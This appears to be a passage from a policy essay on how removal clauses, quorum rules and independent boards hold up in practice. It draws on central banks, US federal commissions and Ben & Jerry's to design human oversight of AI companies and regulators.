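Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would put a regulator for advanced AI inside the Commerce Department. The wording of their removal clauses now matters less than it would have a year earlier. If a bill doesn't mention removal, the official who appoints the regulator can normally also dismiss them. If it sets a term of years but no grounds for removal, the term caps the regulator's time in office but doesn't guarantee it, as the Supreme Court said in the Cook case. If a bill requires cause, *Slaughter* probably makes the requirement unenforceable. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's test, that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An order forbidding a company to release a model would meet that test.

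Congress might try to fit the regulator into one of the exceptions. It could let the commerce secretary appoint the head as an "inferior officer", meaning an official whose superior ranks below the president. The Supreme Court has twice allowed limits on dismissing such officers. But its recent cases confined that exception to people with limited duties and no policymaking role, and someone who can stop the release of a major AI model hardly fits. A better candidate is a separate tribunal, modeled on the Tax Court, that only hears disputes about the regulator's decisions. Its judges might keep for-cause protection, although the Court has not yet ruled that they can.

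A bill could also tie the agency's powers to its members' independence. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the majority did not decide whether the FTC's powers can survive without its removal clause. A bill could state that the new agency's powers cannot, so that a court striking down the clause would also end the agency's power to license or block models. That would stop a president from inheriting a powerful agency that Congress had meant to be independent. But it would also give every AI developer a stronger reason to attack the removal clause in court than the Nevada audit firm had when it did so, because winning would end the agency's power over the developer's models.

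More practical measures leave the president's right to dismiss intact but make it less useful. Congress can require Senate confirmation of replacements. It can also require more than a bare majority for decisions, so that a president's appointees need at least one vote from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. A deadlocked AI regulator would keep a model off the market if developers need approval before release, but would let it through if they can release unless the agency objects.

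Congress can also write fact-finding duties into the law, such as requirements to publish test results and to give written reasons for overruling the testers. A president could still dismiss the regulator, but the evidence would be public before the replacement took office.

*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officers. It does not stop a state from protecting its own AI regulator, if the state's constitution allows, or a company from giving safety board members a full removal clause. A company's charter could list narrow grounds for removal, send any accusation to an independent arbitrator and keep the member in place until the arbitrator rules. The company's owners might still be able to amend that charter.

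## How removal rules have held at central banks

Central banks provide the best-measured evidence on whether written protections hold. Nearly every country has a central bank, most central bank laws protect the governor in some way, and economists have recorded who held the job over many decades. Because politicians tend to put short-term growth ahead of stable prices, researchers often use inflation to test whether a central bank is independent in practice.

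### Scoring the law

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 features, each from 0 to 1, with 1 the most independent. Four of the features concern the governor: the length of the term, who makes the appointment, the grounds for dismissal, and whether the governor may hold another government office. A law with no provision for dismissal scores 1 on that feature, a law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and a law that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0.

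Argentina and the United States in the 1980s show how the scoring works.

| | Argentina | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Who appoints | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Dismissal | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Other government office | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average for the governor | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Overall legal index | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Changes of governor per year, 1950–89 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The American scores apparently describe the Federal Reserve chair's four-year post, not the other governors' 14-year seats. Argentina gave its governor stronger legal protection than the United States gave the chair, yet Argentine governors lasted about 13 months on average and American chairs nearly eight years.

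The average for the governor makes up a fifth of the overall index, so Argentina's 0.58 contributes 0.12. Its rules on who makes monetary policy add 0.01, its stated objectives 0.06, and its limits on lending to the government 0.21, for a total of 0.40. The dismissal clause has a weight of one-twentieth. If Argentine law had let the president dismiss the governor at will, the country's index would have fallen only from 0.40 to 0.36. A high score for legal independence is therefore weak evidence that the governor is hard to remove.

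### Counting departures

Cukierman and colleagues added a second measure, the average number of governor changes per year, because laws leave gaps and governments do not always follow them. Argentina's law set a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever a new government, or even a new finance minister, took office, so the governor could be replaced early without anyone breaking the law.

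A central bank's independence probably suffers badly once it changes governors more than 0.2 to 0.25 times a year, because governors then serve for less time than the politicians who appoint them. No industrial country averaged more than 0.2 changes a year between 1950 and 1989, but more than half of the developing countries did. The length of the legal term explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover, and the rank correlation between turnover and the index of legal independence was roughly zero.

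The two measures also predicted inflation in different groups of countries. In industrial countries, Cukierman and colleagues found that stronger laws were associated with lower inflation, but the limits on lending accounted for this result and the rules about the governor added nothing significant. In developing countries, the law made no detectable difference, but higher turnover was associated with higher inflation. A rise from one change of governor every five years to one every two was associated with money losing about eight percentage points more of its value each year.

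A central bank governor's departure is more suspicious when it comes just after an election. In 1995 Cukierman and Webb therefore measured how often governors left within six months of a change of government, and called this the central bank's political vulnerability. They found it was higher in developing countries than in industrial ones. The measure has to be compared with a baseline, because governors who serve five years on average have roughly a one in ten chance of leaving in any six months, whoever is in power.

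### What predicts an early exit

High turnover of central bank governors may be a result of inflation as well as a cause, since a government may dismiss a governor who has failed to control inflation. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job*, tested this with data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. A governor was more likely to be replaced in a given year when inflation was higher, when there was more political and regime instability, when elections took place, and when more of the term had elapsed. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries. They concluded that turnover was a poor indicator of central bank independence.

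A follow-up by the same economists, *When is a central bank governor replaced* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010), covers only governors who left before their legal terms ended. Instability, elections and the share of the term already served again raised the risk, as did a larger volume of private credit relative to the economy. The effect of elections is the most relevant to removal rules, because an election is not evidence of misconduct and should not make a governor's early departure more likely if a fixed term works as intended.

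Turnover among central bank governors is more informative when researchers separate the reasons for it. Vuletin and Zhu (2011) found that inflation rose after governments removed governors early or replaced them with allies, but not after routine replacements at the end of a term.

### Stronger laws and more political governors

Central bank laws protect independence much more than they did when Cukierman and colleagues scored them. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) describes the most comprehensive dataset, which covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and scores the rules on personnel separately. According to IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt, legal reforms after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in seven. But Romelli (2021) found that the significant gains were in a few parts of the law, such as the bank's objectives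 and its lending to the government. A country's overall independence score can therefore rise a lot even if its removal clause doesn't change.

Governments have also found ways around the stronger laws. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rates each governor's independence at the time of appointment, using ties to the government, international press reports and a survey of 262 academic economists. About 45% of the governors shared the ruling party's ideology, and 27% came directly from a government job.

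Reforms to the rules on governors' appointment, terms and dismissal did not lead to more independent governors. Where the central bank could also set monetary policy, these reforms were associated with noticeably more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues think governments may be trying to undo the reforms by choosing loyal governors. This association was weaker in countries under outside scrutiny because they were joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund.

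Their explanation draws on *When Does Policy Reform Work* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which argues that a reform cannot be judged apart from the politics that caused the original problem. A government that still wants cheap money after losing one means of getting it will look for another. Hungary's government, for instance, enlarged the council that sets interest rates. Pressure can also become personal. In Greece, prosecutors charged the wife of Yannis Stournaras, the central bank's governor, and a court acquitted her years later. Many people saw the case as an attempt to make him resign.

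The most recent study, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026), covers dismissals and appointments together. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell examined 132 changes of governor in 27 countries and the euro area between 2000 and 2024, and used news reports from the time to classify 50 of them as politically motivated. Politically motivated changes made up 48% of the total in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in such a change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others.

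These figures include more than dismissals. Bolhuis and colleagues also counted cases in which a governor's term ended normally and a political ally took over, as well as refusals to renew a term. India's Raghuram Rajan, for example, left in 2016 after public attacks on him, without the two-year extension that every governor over the previous two decades had received. As in the older research, a country's score for legal independence had almost no relationship to its share of politically motivated changes.

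After a politically motivated change of central bank governor, interest rates fell while inflation and economic growth rose, so the government got some of what it wanted, at least for a while. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor held unorthodox views, and in those cases they rose by about one percentage point more than in comparable countries.

### Argentina in 2010

By 2010 Argentina's central bank law gave the governor a six-year term. The president could dismiss the governor for misconduct or neglect of duty, but first had to seek the advice of a committee of senior members of Congress.

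In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered Argentina's central bank by decree to hand over about $6.6 billion of its foreign currency reserves to repay government debt. The governor, Martín Redrado, delayed the transfer. On 6 January the government asked him to resign, and he refused. The next day Fernández dismissed him by emergency decree, citing misconduct and neglect of duty, without consulting the congressional committee.

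A judge reinstated Redrado a day later and blocked the transfer. But later in January police stopped him from entering the bank, and on 29 January he announced his resignation. The government refused to accept it, waited for the committee's opinion and formally dismissed him on 3 February, less than eight months before his term was due to end. His successor, Mercedes Marcó del Pont, came from the state-owned Banco de la Nación. In March the bank transferred reserves under new decrees, and in 2012 Congress loosened the legal limits on its lending to the government.

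The clause delayed Redrado's removal by less than a month and brought the dispute before a court and Congress while the money was still in the bank. But the committee could only advise, so once the president had asked for its opinion, she could remove him as she had intended. The custom of governors leaving when governments change also survived. Bolhuis and colleagues classify Alejandro Vanoli's departure in 2015 as forced, after the incoming president, Mauricio Macri, called him unqualified.

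### Turkey from 2019 to 2021

Cukierman and colleagues scored Turkey's 1980s dismissal rule at 0.83, the same high score as Argentina's. The central bank law allowed dismissal only on narrow grounds, such as taking a forbidden outside job, and from 2001 it set a five-year term for the governor. In July 2018, as Turkey moved to a powerful executive presidency, decrees removed the five-year term from the law and gave the president broad power to appoint and dismiss senior officials.

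The governor, Murat Çetinkaya, kept the bank's main interest rate at 24% through the first half of 2019, while President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wanted it lower. Erdoğan used the new powers to dismiss him by decree on 6 July, and said afterwards that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions on interest rates. The older clause was meant to prevent removal over this kind of policy disagreement. Çetinkaya received no hearing, and no court reinstated him.

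His deputy, Murat Uysal, took over and cut the rate to 8.25% by May 2020. The lira fell sharply that year, and Erdoğan dismissed Uysal in November. The next governor, the former finance minister Naci Ağbal, raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed him on 20 March 2021, two days after the last increase and less than five months after appointing him. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. Ağbal's replacement, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for Erdoğan's party, began cutting rates that September, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Rising world energy prices contributed, but few economists doubt that the rate cuts made inflation much worse.

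Ağbal's case also shows that a governor's ties to the government can be a poor guide to his independence. He came from Erdoğan's circle, yet he raised rates and lost his job for it. Obedience did not make the post secure either, since Uysal did broadly what Erdoğan wanted and also lost his job.

### Do removal clauses make a difference?

The near-zero correlations don't show that removal clauses are useless. Governments that expect to respect a central bank may not bother to write strong protections, while countries with a history of interference may write them because they need them. The clauses could then be preventing some dismissals even if the countries that have them dismiss governors as often as the rest.

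The good record of rich countries is not enough to show that the law protects governors. Strong courts, a free press and voters who dislike inflation can all discourage a government from dismissing a governor, and they also make a protective law more likely to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports a similar objection from critics of this research, that a public desire for stability may produce independent central banks instead of the other way round. Ioannidou and colleagues tried to address such problems by using reforms in neighbouring countries to predict reforms at home, and still found no gain in governors' independence. This method makes their result more convincing, though neighbours may share political trends as well as laws.

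Turnover is also a flawed measure of independence. A governor who leaves early for a better job counts the same as one whom a president forced out. And a government has no need to dismiss a governor who follows its orders, which Cukierman and colleagues suspected explained some of the lowest turnover rates, including those of Iceland and Britain. If one governor resists a president and loses the job after two years, while another gives in and serves for ten, the second bank will look more independent.

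The individual cases are more informative than the averages because they show how each clause failed. In Argentina, the president had to consult a committee but could ignore its advice. In Turkey, the president's side rewrote the rules a year before using them. Governors, including Cook and Rimšēvičs, did better where a court could examine the government's reasons and restore them to office. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that a removal clause can protect a member if someone outside the overseen party's control enforces it and the overseen party cannot change it alone. The evidence that the exact list of grounds for removal matters is much weaker.

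### From central banks to AI companies

The chief executive of an AI company in Delaware cannot issue decrees or send police to keep a director out of a building, and a dismissed director can go to a court the company does not control. In this respect, the company is more like a rich country than like Turkey, so a well-drafted removal clause may bind it better than the average across all central banks would suggest. But shareholders can often amend the company's charter with a vote, which is quicker and attracts less attention than changing a national law.

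The finding about loyal appointments probably applies best to AI safety oversight, because it is not specific to monetary policy. If a company's owners can no longer dismiss safety overseers but still choose them, they have a stronger reason to choose people who will not object. Research on boards that fill up with directors appointed during a chief executive's tenure is consistent with this. Making members harder to remove without changing who appoints them could make an oversight body more compliant.

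Investors also help protect central banks from political interference, but they may not do the same for AI overseers. They tend to sell a country's bonds and currency when they think its government has captured the central bank. The fall in the lira after Ağbal's dismissal was an immediate and public penalty. Investors in an AI company might welcome the removal of someone who was delaying a profitable product. They could sell their shares if they expected an accident or a lawsuit, but the people most at risk from an unsafe model may not be shareholders.

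It will also be harder to learn from experience which protections work for AI safety bodies. Economists still disagree about which ones work for central banks, even with decades of monthly inflation figures from nearly every country. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, serious accidents may be rare, and outsiders may never hear about an unsafe release that an oversight body prevented. Counting dismissals would be particularly misleading, since the members of a safety committee may all serve their full terms either because they are well protected or because they never opposed a release.

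## Quorums, vacancies and the number of seats

An oversight body with too many empty seats loses its quorum and cannot act, as happened to the WTO's Appellate Body. The party it oversees can therefore stop it without placing any allies on it. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists 15 US federal commissions that had no quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. In eight cases, the immediate cause was that the president removed members. Most of the others lost members through resignations or expired terms, but one, a licensing body for insurance agents, has never had any members.

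### Counting all seats or only filled ones

Under the traditional common-law rule, a majority of the members makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can decide. When there are vacancies, a quorum could mean a majority of all the seats or only of the members in office. On a five-seat body, the two rules work out as follows.

| Members in office | Needed if all five seats count | Needed if only filled seats count |
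|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 (cannot act) | 2 |
| 1 | 3 (cannot act) | 1 |

Suppose a five-member body needs a majority for a quorum. If all seats count, three departures stop the body from acting. If only filled seats count, it can act until the last member leaves, but an overseen party that can dismiss members could remove four and keep the friendliest, who would then hold all the body's powers. The overseen party would not have to appoint anyone or get anyone confirmed. If the body's job is to approve AI models before release, one compliant member who can approve everything is worse than a body that cannot meet.

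Some American commissions do allow very small numbers to act. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission normally needs three members, but if fewer are in office, those who remain are enough. It fell from five members to one in 2025 after four resigned. The regulator of credit unions announced that its last member was a quorum after President Trump had removed the others. Bednar and Phillips found that almost half of the 76 commissions they studied had no quorum or voting rules in their founding statutes, and that commissions tend to write themselves flexible ones. Flexibility is no help if everyone goes, as happened at the Election Assistance Commission, according to Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*

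### New Process Steel and the two-member board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides disputes between employers, workers and unions. In 1947 Congress expanded it from three seats to five and raised its quorum from two to three. Congress also allowed the board to delegate its powers to a group of at least three members, with a quorum of two.

In December 2007 the board had four members, two of whom held temporary appointments due to end within days. The four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three, Wilma Liebman, Peter Schaumber and Peter Kirsanow, effective 28 December. Kirsanow's temporary appointment expired three days later. Liebman and Schaumber then acted as a quorum of the three-member group and decided almost 600 cases in 27 months.

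A company that lost two of those cases took its challenge to the U.S. Supreme Court. The government relied on a clause that made two members a quorum of the group, and on another under which a vacancy did not impair the remaining members' right to use the board's powers. In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), five justices rejected this reading and put all of the two-member decisions in doubt. They held that the group had to keep three members. Otherwise the board could satisfy the law by including a third person for one minute before her term ended, and two members could then run it indefinitely.

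Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought the text allowed the arrangement and argued that Congress could hardly have wanted the board to close for years. He saw a quorum as a minimum that guards against unrepresentative decisions, not as a sign of how many members Congress thought ideal. He was right about the harm of closing the board. But the majority's reading is safer for an oversight body, because a quorum can't guard against unrepresentative decisions if members can avoid it by delegating their power.

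The ruling did not cast doubt on the board's earlier delegations to staff, such as giving its general counsel the power to conduct litigation. A body that expects vacancies may therefore be able to continue some work through its staff, even if its last two members cannot decide cases.

### The privacy board since 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how American counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy, has five seats and a quorum of three. In January 2025 it had four members, three Democrats and one Republican, Beth Williams. On 21 January a White House official asked two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They did not, and Trump dismissed them. The third Democrat, the chair, was already due to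 leave, so only Williams remained. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, although staff could continue work the board had already approved.

A federal judge ordered the two men reinstated on 21 May 2025. On 1 July an appeals court suspended that order, and in October it postponed the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members.

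Because of the delay, the court's decision can no longer restore the board's quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that Felten's had expired and that he could stay only until January 2026. If LeBlanc wins and rejoins Williams, the board will have two members, one fewer than it needs to act.

The board still published a staff report in April 2026, after it had lost its quorum. The report covered Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, which was due to expire that month unless Congress renewed it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the report as largely favourable. The report suggested that a fall in the FBI's searches for Americans' information might cause it to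 miss threats.

The staff relied on rules that the board had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. PCLOB's *Policy 102-01* passes the chair's authority to the remaining members and lets them hire staff "even if only one Member remains". Williams has defended the board as "open for business", pointing out that its staff also made recommendations during a gap in 2021 and 2022. A critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nextgov that the report was "not a real PCLOB report". The findings may be sound, but no member with a different view was there to question them or write a dissent. The government obtained a friendly report from its overseer by removing critics on the board, without appointing anyone.

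### One dismissal at the labor board

The NLRB lost its quorum more easily because two of its five seats were already vacant in January 2025. Trump's dismissal of one member, Gwynne Wilcox, left it with only two members, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. JD Supra's *The Practical (and Legal) Implications of the NLRB’s Unwritten “Three-Vote Rule”* puts the resulting backlog at more than 500 charges of unfair labor practices and disputes over union representation.

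New appointments restored the board's quorum in December 2025, the same month that an appeals court upheld Wilcox's dismissal. In early 2026 the board had two Republican appointees and one Democratic one, the minimum for a quorum, according to Proskauer's *Full DC Circuit Declines to Review Former NLRB Member Wilcox’s Suit*. That January it authorised its regional directors to process charges and run union elections if it lost its quorum again. The Supreme Court refused to hear Wilcox's case in October 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

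Who gains when an oversight body loses its quorum depends on what happens while it can't act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, lost its quorum in March 2025, while the administration was dismissing thousands of them. During an earlier gap, from 2017 to 2022, about 3,800 cases piled up. The employer's decisions stood in the meantime, and an appeals court would not let employees bypass the board and sue directly.

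### Adding seats

If *c* members of an oversight body are critics of the party it oversees and *a* are allies, that party needs to add *c* − *a* + 1 seats, all filled with allies, to gain a majority.

| Critics to allies now | New seats for a tie | New seats for a majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 4 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 to 5 |
| 5 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 6 |
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 to 6 |

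If the body has to vote to stop an action, a tied vote lets the action go ahead. A casting vote can also settle a tie in management's favour, which is why a vacant board seat matters at Anthropic, where the chief executive has a casting vote.

Extra seats can disable a body even if nobody fills them. Suppose a five-seat body has three members left, and its quorum is a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. The three members can still conduct business. If the overseen party enlarges the body to seven seats and leaves the new ones empty, the quorum rises to four and they no longer can.

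In December 2011, Hungary passed a law that allowed its central bank's rate-setting council to grow from seven members to nine and made room for a third deputy governor. The bank's governor, András Simor, had clashed with Viktor Orbán's government over economic policy. The government could already win votes on the council, because parliament, which Orbán's party controlled, had chosen four of the seven members that March. But it would have lost its majority if one of the four had changed sides. With two more allies, it would have had a majority of six to three, and two members would have had to defect to overturn it.

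The European Central Bank objected that the changes threatened the Hungarian central bank's independence. The European Commission and the International Monetary Fund broke off talks with Hungary about a loan, and in January 2012 the Commission began legal proceedings. Hungary amended the law in July, and the loan talks resumed. The European institutions had considerable leverage because Hungary wanted the loan. An AI company with plenty of investors would be harder to press in this way. The concessions came too late to protect Simor's influence. From August the four members parliament had chosen outvoted him and his deputies to cut interest rates, and in March 2013 Orbán's economy minister succeeded him.

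Enlargement isn't always an attempt at capture. President Harry Truman, who filled the NLRB's new seats in 1947, had vetoed the law that created them. A body may also need more people because its work has grown. An enlargement is easier to trust if it takes effect after the next election or gives the new seats to someone other than the overseen party.

### High quorums and absent members

A high quorum makes it harder for a few members to rush through a decision while their colleagues are away, but it also lets a few members block decisions by staying away. The figures below are for a five-seat body that decides by a majority of those present.

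| Quorum | Fewest votes that can pass a decision | Absences that stop the body |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

On a five-member board, raising the quorum from three to four prevents two members from deciding for everyone, but it also lets two absentees block a safety investigation. Raising it to five gives no further protection against a small group and lets any one member halt all business by staying away.

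Members may be absent for innocent or tactical reasons. The Federal Trade Commission once required three of its five members to take part, but had to relax the rule in 2005 because its chair so often stepped aside from cases. Bednar and Phillips recall rumours in 2017 that the only Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission would resign to prevent it from repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic.

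A better rule for a five-seat body is a quorum of three and at least three votes for any decision. Two members then cannot act alone, and two absentees cannot block three members who agree. The drawback is that those three may decide without hearing from an absent member who might have changed someone's mind. Requiring notice of every meeting and the decisions planned for it reduces that risk.

### Six remedies and their faults

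A charter can fix the number of seats, which blocks enlargement as long as the overseen party cannot amend the charter alone. A fixed number does not address vacancies, and it also prevents the body from adding a specialist when its work changes.

An appointing power that wants a seat empty can ignore the deadline for filling it if nothing happens when the date passes. Where a second body confirms candidates, it needs a deadline too. President Obama nominated ten of the 13 directors of the insurance licensing body, but the Senate never voted on them.

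A deadline for filling a seat is more effective if someone else can fill the seat once the deadline passes. A company's charter might give this default power to an oversight body's remaining members when shareholders have left a seat empty for 60 days. But whoever holds the default power has a reason to obstruct the ordinary process, and members who can fill vacancies on their own body may accidentally make it self-perpetuating. Giving the default power to the overseen party is fast, but worse. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, lost its quorum when terms expired on 20 January 2025, and Trump restored it within six weeks by naming acting members. Congress could not let the remaining members choose new ones, because the Constitution requires the president to nominate senior federal officers.

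Holdover rules work only if members are willing to stay. Raymond Limon could have remained on the Merit Systems Protection Board for up to another year but retired on the last day of his term in February 2025. Had he stayed, the board would have kept two of its three members and its quorum, unless Trump had dismissed him too. The NLRB's statute has no holdover rule.

Delegating powers in advance keeps routine work going but can let whoever is left act in the body's name, as the privacy board's staff report shows. A narrower delegation would let staff finish investigations, preserve evidence and publish test results, but reserve recommendations and approvals for a quorum. Staff would still be vulnerable if the party they oversee could dismiss them or cut their budget. Bednar and Phillips warn that commissions sometimes put delegations in staff manuals, which makes it hard for outsiders to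 tell who may do what.

The most powerful remedy is to require the safety body's approval before an overseen act, such as a model's release, can go ahead. An empty body then blocks the release just as a deadlocked one would. When the Federal Communications Commission lost its quorum in June 2025, the decisions likely to be delayed included approvals of large mergers, so the companies involved had a reason to want its seats filled. A similar rule can apply to ongoing activities if permission for them expires, as Section 702 does unless Congress renews it.

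Such a rule can also do harm. A resignation or long illness could delay an urgent security fix as well as a risky new model, so the rule should list the acts it covers and exempt emergency repairs. Members could also use it to extract concessions unrelated to safety. Because an empty body no longer helps the overseen party, that party has a stronger reason to fill the seats quickly with allies. The quorum must be based on all seats, including vacant ones, or a single remaining member who favors that party could approve the release.

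## Ben and Jerry's independent board and its owner

From 2000 until early 2026, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a self-perpetuating board to protect its social mission from the company that owned it. The owner had promised in writing not to remove the independent directors unless most of them asked it to. They never made such a request, but all of them were off the board by late January 2026.

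### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and combined selling ice cream with promoting progressive politics. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value and potential buyers were pursuing it. Unilever, a consumer goods group, paid $43.60 a share under the merger agreement attached to *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022). To close the deal, it accepted limits on its control that Fried and Reiter believe no company had tried before.

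| | Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 9 of 11 | 2, one of them for the chief executive |
| Choosing members | Elect their own colleagues, successors and chair | Fills its own two seats |
| Removing an independent director | Only if a majority of them request it | No power of its own |
| Chief executive | One or two directors must be consulted in good faith | Appoints |
| Main responsibilities | Social mission, integrity of the brand, charitable giving | Finance, operations and everything not given to the board |

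The board could also stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand's integrity.

Most of the first independent directors came from the old board. Food Online (2000) quoted a participant as saying that the new board, which included the founders, was "still dominated by Ben & Jerry's". So the owner had not picked the directors who would select the rest.

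The removal clause looked strong. According to slides from a campaign group, Free Ben & Jerry's (2026), the parent could remove a board member only at the written request of a majority of the independent directors then in office, and the clause stated that it "shall not otherwise remove" any member. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, thought the board's permanence set the deal apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," the former directors quote him as saying in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

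The board had less power than the allocation of its seats suggests. It could forbid some things, but it had nobody to carry out its own decisions because every employee answered to a chief executive whom Unilever had appointed. This mattered little while the board and Unilever settled their differences in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that the closure would harm the local economy, and it says Unilever then dropped the plan.

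### The decision on Israel

In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the territory Israel has controlled since 1967. A licensee, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. He could not easily stop selling in the settlements, because Israeli law bars sellers from discriminating between customers by location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

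The chief executive also added a sentence to the announcement, against the board's wishes, promising that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had won the decision but did not control the company's website, so it had to go to NBC News to disown the sentence.

Unilever bore most of the reaction. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of the company's shares. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion at the time. The sales embarrassed Unilever, but other investors bought the shares.

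The effect on the share price is much harder to measure. Fried and Reiter report a fall of almost $10 billion within a very short period, while Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also published disappointing results and warned about rising commodity costs in the same week as the announcement, and neither figure separates the two causes. The resignation of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, in September 2022 also has more than one possible cause. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged him to end the boycott and had since joined Unilever's board, but Jope had also damaged his standing with a failed bid for a drug company's consumer business.

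### Selling the asset

Unilever could not outvote the independent directors, so it took the disputed business out of their control. Zinger had sued over his licence. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic, so he no longer needed anyone's consent to renew the licence.

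The board's veto over licensing let it stop the chief executive, but Unilever, the parent company, made this transfer itself. Unilever could also cite its responsibility for finance and operations. The independent directors considered the sale a breach of the merger agreement, but it had already closed when they sued on 5 July.

The case ended in a settlement that December, and Zinger kept the business. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. A 2023 amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years, to be spent on Palestinian almonds or directly on the farmers who grow them.

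An AI company could get round a safety committee in much the same way. Even if the committee can stop the chief executive from releasing a model, the company's parent could license the model to an affiliate that the committee doesn't oversee. The committee's veto therefore has to cover sales, licences and transfers by the owner as well as decisions by management.

### The second lawsuit and the chief executive

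The settlement led to a new dispute in November 2024, when the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and suppressing statements about Gaza, and later of stopping criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censorship. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably in refusing Mittal's first choice of charities, so some of the board's complaints were weaker than others.

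In March 2025 the directors told the court that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, who had worked at the company for more than 30 years. They said Unilever was punishing him for cooperating with them and had not consulted them in good faith, as the agreement required. Unilever maintains that he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Jochanan Senf, a Unilever veteran, replaced him. Whichever account is right, the duty to consult gave the board no power to keep a chief executive it trusted.

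That June, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. It said the trustees had resisted an audit. Some trustees, including Mittal, also sat on the independent board. Greenfield resigned from the company in protest in September.

### How the independent seats emptied

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum, in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake. About a week later, on 15 December, Ben & Jerry's announced three changes to the board's rules:

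- a limit of nine years' service, counting years already served;
- a requirement to comply with Magnum's Code of Business Integrity;
- a schedule for board meetings, with rules on how directors must treat others.

The board then had eight members, six independent. The term limit disqualified three of the six, including Mittal, who had joined in 2007 and become chair in 2018, as BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025) reported. She had said earlier that month she would not resign. Formally, the three became ineligible for annual re-election in 2026, according to FoodBev's *Ben & Jerry's to remove three board members following implementation of term limits* (2025).

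The other three independent directors left in January 2026. Fried and Reiter say they resigned rather than sign the code. The directors have told the court that Magnum in effect removed all six without the required written request. Magnum also blocked their attempt to appoint a new director, Chris Miller. By 23 January only two board members remained, both linked to Magnum or Unilever.

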